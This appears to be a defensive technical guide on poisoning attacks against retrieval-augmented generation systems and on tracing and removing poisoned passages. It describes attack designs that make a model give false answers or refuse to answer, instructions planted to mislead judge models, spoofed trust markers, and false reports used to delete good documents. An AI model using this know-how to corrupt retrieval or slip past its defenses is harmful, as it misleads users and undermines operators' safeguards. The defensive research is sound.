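HotpotQA is also the dataset where CamoDocs does best. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, it did better than PoisonedRAG against only two of the seven defenses, TrustRAG and the search for a copied question. Documents that don't repeat the question are less likely to be retrieved, so avoiding one defense can make an attack less successful against the others. An operator should therefore keep the standard attacks in the test set after adding adaptive ones.

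In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) design the planted passages as a set. Most support the false answer in different styles and for different reasons, and one casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They tested this attack on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using three models, against an undefended system and eight defenses, including TrustRAG, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. It matched or beat earlier attacks in most configurations, with the largest gains against defenses that cluster passages or look for conflicts between them.

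This is evidence that such defenses succeed partly because the poisoned passages usually used to test them are alike. The attacker fixed the passages in advance and got no feedback from the defense or the answering model, so this isn't a full adaptive test of any of the defenses. An attacker with feedback might do better.

Chen and colleagues also use a stricter definition of attack success, under which the response must contain the attacker's answer and not the correct one. "One source says Fuji, but the answer is Everest" doesn't count under this definition, which removes many of the false alarms that Dahal and Xiong found. But the definition also excludes "Mount Fuji, although older sources say Everest", which would mislead the user. Attacks written as corrections are especially likely to produce responses like this second one. The tester still has to read some of the responses, because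 strict matching can make a defense look better than it is and ordinary matching can make it look worse.

Before an adaptive test begins, the operator should decide how much time, money and access the attacker will have, and report these with the result. Finding no successful attack after an afternoon's work is weak evidence that the defense works. The operator should also keep any passages that beat the defense and run them again whenever the model, the retriever, k or a threshold changes, since any of these changes can make a previously effective defense fail.

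## Tracing and removing poisoned documents after a wrong answer

Even a well-tested defense will let some poisoned passages through, and the operator may first learn of one when a user reports a wrong answer. The operator then has to find the passages that caused the error, remove them and check that the answer changes. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this traceback and treats it as a separate stage of defense, after retrieval, reranking and generation.

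### Responding to a report

A careful response has six steps:

1. Save the query, the answer, the retrieved passages, the full prompt, and the versions of the index and the model.
2. Confirm that the system really gave this answer, and check against a source outside the collection that it is wrong.
3. Identify the passages responsible.
4. Take them out of the live index, but keep copies.
5. Ask the question again, in several wordings.
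6. Search for related documents from the same source.

The system has to record most of the first step's evidence when it answers, because the index may have changed by the time anyone complains. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs the ranked list of passages, the passages that went into the prompt, and their positions in it.

With this record, investigators can rerun the saved prompt without the suspect passages, as in the four-answer test, to see whether those passages caused the wrong answer. They can also use it to run a fresh search on the cleaned index and check whether users would still get that answer.

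Some wrong answers come from the model's training rather than from retrieved passages. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) suggest asking the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from training. This check identified 97% of the wrong answers they had collected with no attack under way. However, it would miss an attack that planted an outdated fact the model still gives without passages.

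Finally, the operator can look up what else the account behind the removed passages added, especially around the same time, and search for near-copies of those passages. If someone took over an honest account, its older documents may be fine. An agent's notes also need checking, since the agent may have copied the false claim into them. The logs show which other answers used the removed passages, so the operator can warn the people who received those answers.

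### Why one pass is not enough

Suppose an attacker has planted four Fuji passages for the mountain query. The system retrieves five passages, and at first only two of them are planted.

| Rank | First search | After removing Fuji A and B | After removing Fuji C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuji A | Everest 1 | Everest 1 |
| 2 | Everest 1 | Everest 2 | Everest 2 |
| 3 | Fuji B | Mountaineering | Mountaineering |
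| 4 | Everest 2 | Fuji C | Everest 3 |
| 5 | Mountaineering | Fuji D | Mauna Kea |

If the operator removes only Fuji A, Fuji C moves into fifth place. If the operator removes both A and B, C and D move into the top five, so the model still receives two Fuji passages out of five. That was enough for most attacks to succeed in the early PoisonedRAG tests.

RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeats the search until this stops happening:

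1. It retrieves the top k passages for the reported question.
2. It shows a judge model the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time, and asks whether the passage tries to induce that answer. The prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is true.
3. It removes every passage that gets a yes and retrieves again.
4. It stops once the judge has cleared k passages.

In the example, the first round removes Fuji A and B, the second removes C and D, and the third finds nothing.

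Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each attack and question set, with k = 5 and five poisoned passages per question. GPT-4o-mini was both the answering model and the judge. The attacks were two versions of PoisonedRAG and an injected instruction. RAGForensics found at least 96.8% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. After it removed the flagged passages, the attacks never succeeded on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, but they still succeeded on 6% to 12% of the HotpotQA questions.

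Stopping the attack often didn't restore the right answer. After the removals, the system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a correct passage for each question, put a marker around it and told the model to prefer marked passages. Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%, which is unsurprising because they tested only questions whose answers they had supplied. An attacker who learned the marker could add it to a poisoned passage, so the system would have to strip it from incoming documents.

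When RAGForensics stops, none of the top k passages supports the reported answer, but some may still be poisoned. If the attacker had also planted passages naming K2, the judge would clear them because they don't support Fuji. A Fuji passage that ranks fortieth for this question would also be missed, and it might rank in the top five for "tallest peak on Earth". The operator should therefore also try several wordings and search by source.

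### Scoring each passage's responsibility

*Who Taught the Lie?*, a later paper from largely the same team, introduces RAGOrigin, which first decides how far down the ranking to look. It asks the question with one batch of k passages at a time and stops when half of the batches tested don't produce the wrong answer. In the mountain example, ranks 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 might both produce Fuji. If the next two batches don't, RAGOrigin stops with 20 passages to examine.

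It then measures three things about each passage:

- how similar the passage is to the question, according to the retriever
- how well a small open model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question

RAGOrigin converts each measurement to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the passages under examination, and takes the mean:

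responsibility = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3

In a made-up example, a Fuji passage has z-scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, which average to a responsibility score of 1.2. An Everest passage is also relevant to the question but makes "Fuji" less likely, so its z-scores might be 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9, which average to 0.17. RAGOrigin then clusters the passages into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

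Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on nine attacks, with GPT-4o-mini, k = 5 and five poisoned passages per question. The table shows the ranges for Natural Questions.

| System and type of attack | Poisoned passages missed | Harmless passages flagged | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, false answer (five attacks) | 0–1% | 4–5% | 0% |
| RAGForensics, refusal (four attacks) | 61–80% | 0–2% | 68–93% |
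| RAGOrigin, false answer | 0% | 0–3% | 0% |
| RAGOrigin, refusal | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

RAGForensics did badly on attacks that make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the poisoned passages that mislead the model judging them. RAGOrigin measures probabilities instead of asking a model for a verdict on each passage. Even if an instruction distorts one of its three scores, the other two stay high. It also missed almost no poisoned text when attackers who knew the method added harmless text, text about another question or optimized gibberish to their passages. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

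These near-perfect results come from cases where an attack was known to have succeeded. The clustering step always produces two groups, so RAGOrigin will label some passages as poisoned even when none are. The separate check for model errors catches only mistakes that the model also makes without retrieval.

Other tools examine only the text in the prompt. *TracLLM* (2025) traces an output to the parts of a long context that contributed most to it, and *AttnTrace* (2025) does this using the model's attention weights. They may explain the reported answer, but they can't find Fuji C and D, which had not yet appeared in a prompt.

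### Finding the planted words

Removing a whole passage discards useful text if an attacker added only one false sentence to a long page. RAGCharacter, the method in *Needle-in-RAG*, looks for the exact characters responsible for the wrong answer. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, hides only the answer's words in the saved prompt, and runs the model again. If the wrong answer persists, it hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, to find the one with the most influence. It then tests sentences and then phrases within that passage, and repeatedly halves the best candidate, down to a minimum of four characters.

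Cui and Liu tested five attacks on six models. They scored the method by F1, which is 1 when the flagged characters match the planted ones exactly and lower when the method misses planted characters or flags others.

| Question set | F1 | Flagged characters outside the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.86–0.98 | 0–13% |
| MS-MARCO | 0.69–0.96 | 0–23% |

The last column isn't comparable with the figures for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin because it is not a false-positive rate for passages. The main results also measure only how accurately the method locates the text, not how often attacks succeed after the operator hides it.

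The test may be easier than it looks, because RAGCharacter first searches for the wrong answer's own words and the planted text is roughly as long as a short answer. When methods flagged whole PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, the planted text made up only about 7% of the flagged characters. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favor attacks that state the false answer explicitly.

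Hiding a few words makes sense only when the rest of the page is legitimate. If the attacker wrote the whole document, the operator should remove all of it. On a wiki with a good version history, restoring the previous version of a page is simpler than hiding words or removing the page.

### Looking for attacks that nobody reports

All three methods work only if someone notices the error. A user who asks about an unfamiliar drug may have no reason to doubt a false answer, and refusals attract even less suspicion. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time under attack.

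TRACE doesn't need a report. It uses token influence attribution, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, apply to the retrieved passages before the model answers. For each token, TRACE calculates

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken at token i

Here x is the text, and y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". The score is high if a small change to the token's embedding would greatly change the probability of that opening. TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighboring ones into phrases. It then finds phrases that recur across passages. Finally, it repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of y and raises an alert if influential tokens still recur.

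If four of five passages name Fuji, the recurring phrase will probably be "Fuji", so the alert also shows the answer the attacker wants. An operator could check that answer and, if it is false, use it to start RAGForensics without waiting for a complaint.

In tests with five PoisonedRAG passages per question and k = 5, TRACE's balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean queries. It identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. A looser setting detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly every test, and a stricter one reduced false alarms to 8%, but no single setting achieved both. TRACE does not remove documents, so it has no attack success rate after removal.

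Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high for live traffic. If attackers had poisoned the results for ten of 10,000 queries, the balanced setting would produce about nine true alerts and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen. Agreement among clean passages can also trigger it, and false alarms rose to 39% on 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the right answer. TRACE would miss a lone poisoned passage, and it needs access to the model's gradients.

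### Honest mistakes and false reports

A passage can cause a wrong answer without being an attack. If an employee forgets to update the travel policy, RAGForensics will flag the old page, since its judge checks only whether the page supports the wrong answer. The final replay won't distinguish the two either, because removing an outdated page changes the answer just as removing a poisoned one does. Either page needs to be corrected or removed, but an honest mistake is no reason to suspend the employee's account. Evidence of intent has to come from other signs, such as hidden text, a burst of similar uploads or a login from an unfamiliar place.

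An attacker can also use the reporting system to remove good documents. Suppose the system correctly answers Everest and the attacker reports this as an error. RAGForensics would keep flagging and removing passages that support Everest, and retrieving replacements, until it had five that didn't. A single planted Fuji passage would then have almost no competition. All three report-based methods assume honest reports, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify each case before the system removes anything.

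Checking the reported answer against an outside source, as in step 2, would stop the attack in this example. If there is no such source, the operator can at least limit how many documents one report can affect and make every removal reversible. A report that would remove dozens of pages by different authors is especially suspicious, since few attackers control that many independent sources.

### Answers that need a planted passage and an honest one

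Tracing is hardest when no single passage supports the wrong answer. Suppose the results include an accurate page about Mauna Kea, and an attacker plants a style guide saying that "highest" always means the distance from base to summit. Together, the two passages lead the model to name Mauna Kea as the highest mountain.

A judge that reads the passages one at a time would probably clear the style guide, which names no mountain, and flag the honest page. Replaying the saved prompt doesn't show which passage is poisoned, because removing either one could restore the answer Everest. Cui and Liu list such interactions between poisoned and honest text as a limitation of their method.

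RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the planted passages in a related attack that needs two of them. But both passages began with the target question, which raised their similarity scores, and both belonged to the attacker. When one of the two is legitimate, the operator can remove each retrieved passage in turn, then each pair, to find the combination responsible. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so this is practical for a serious incident. The operator still has to use the provenance and content of the two documents to decide which one to remove.
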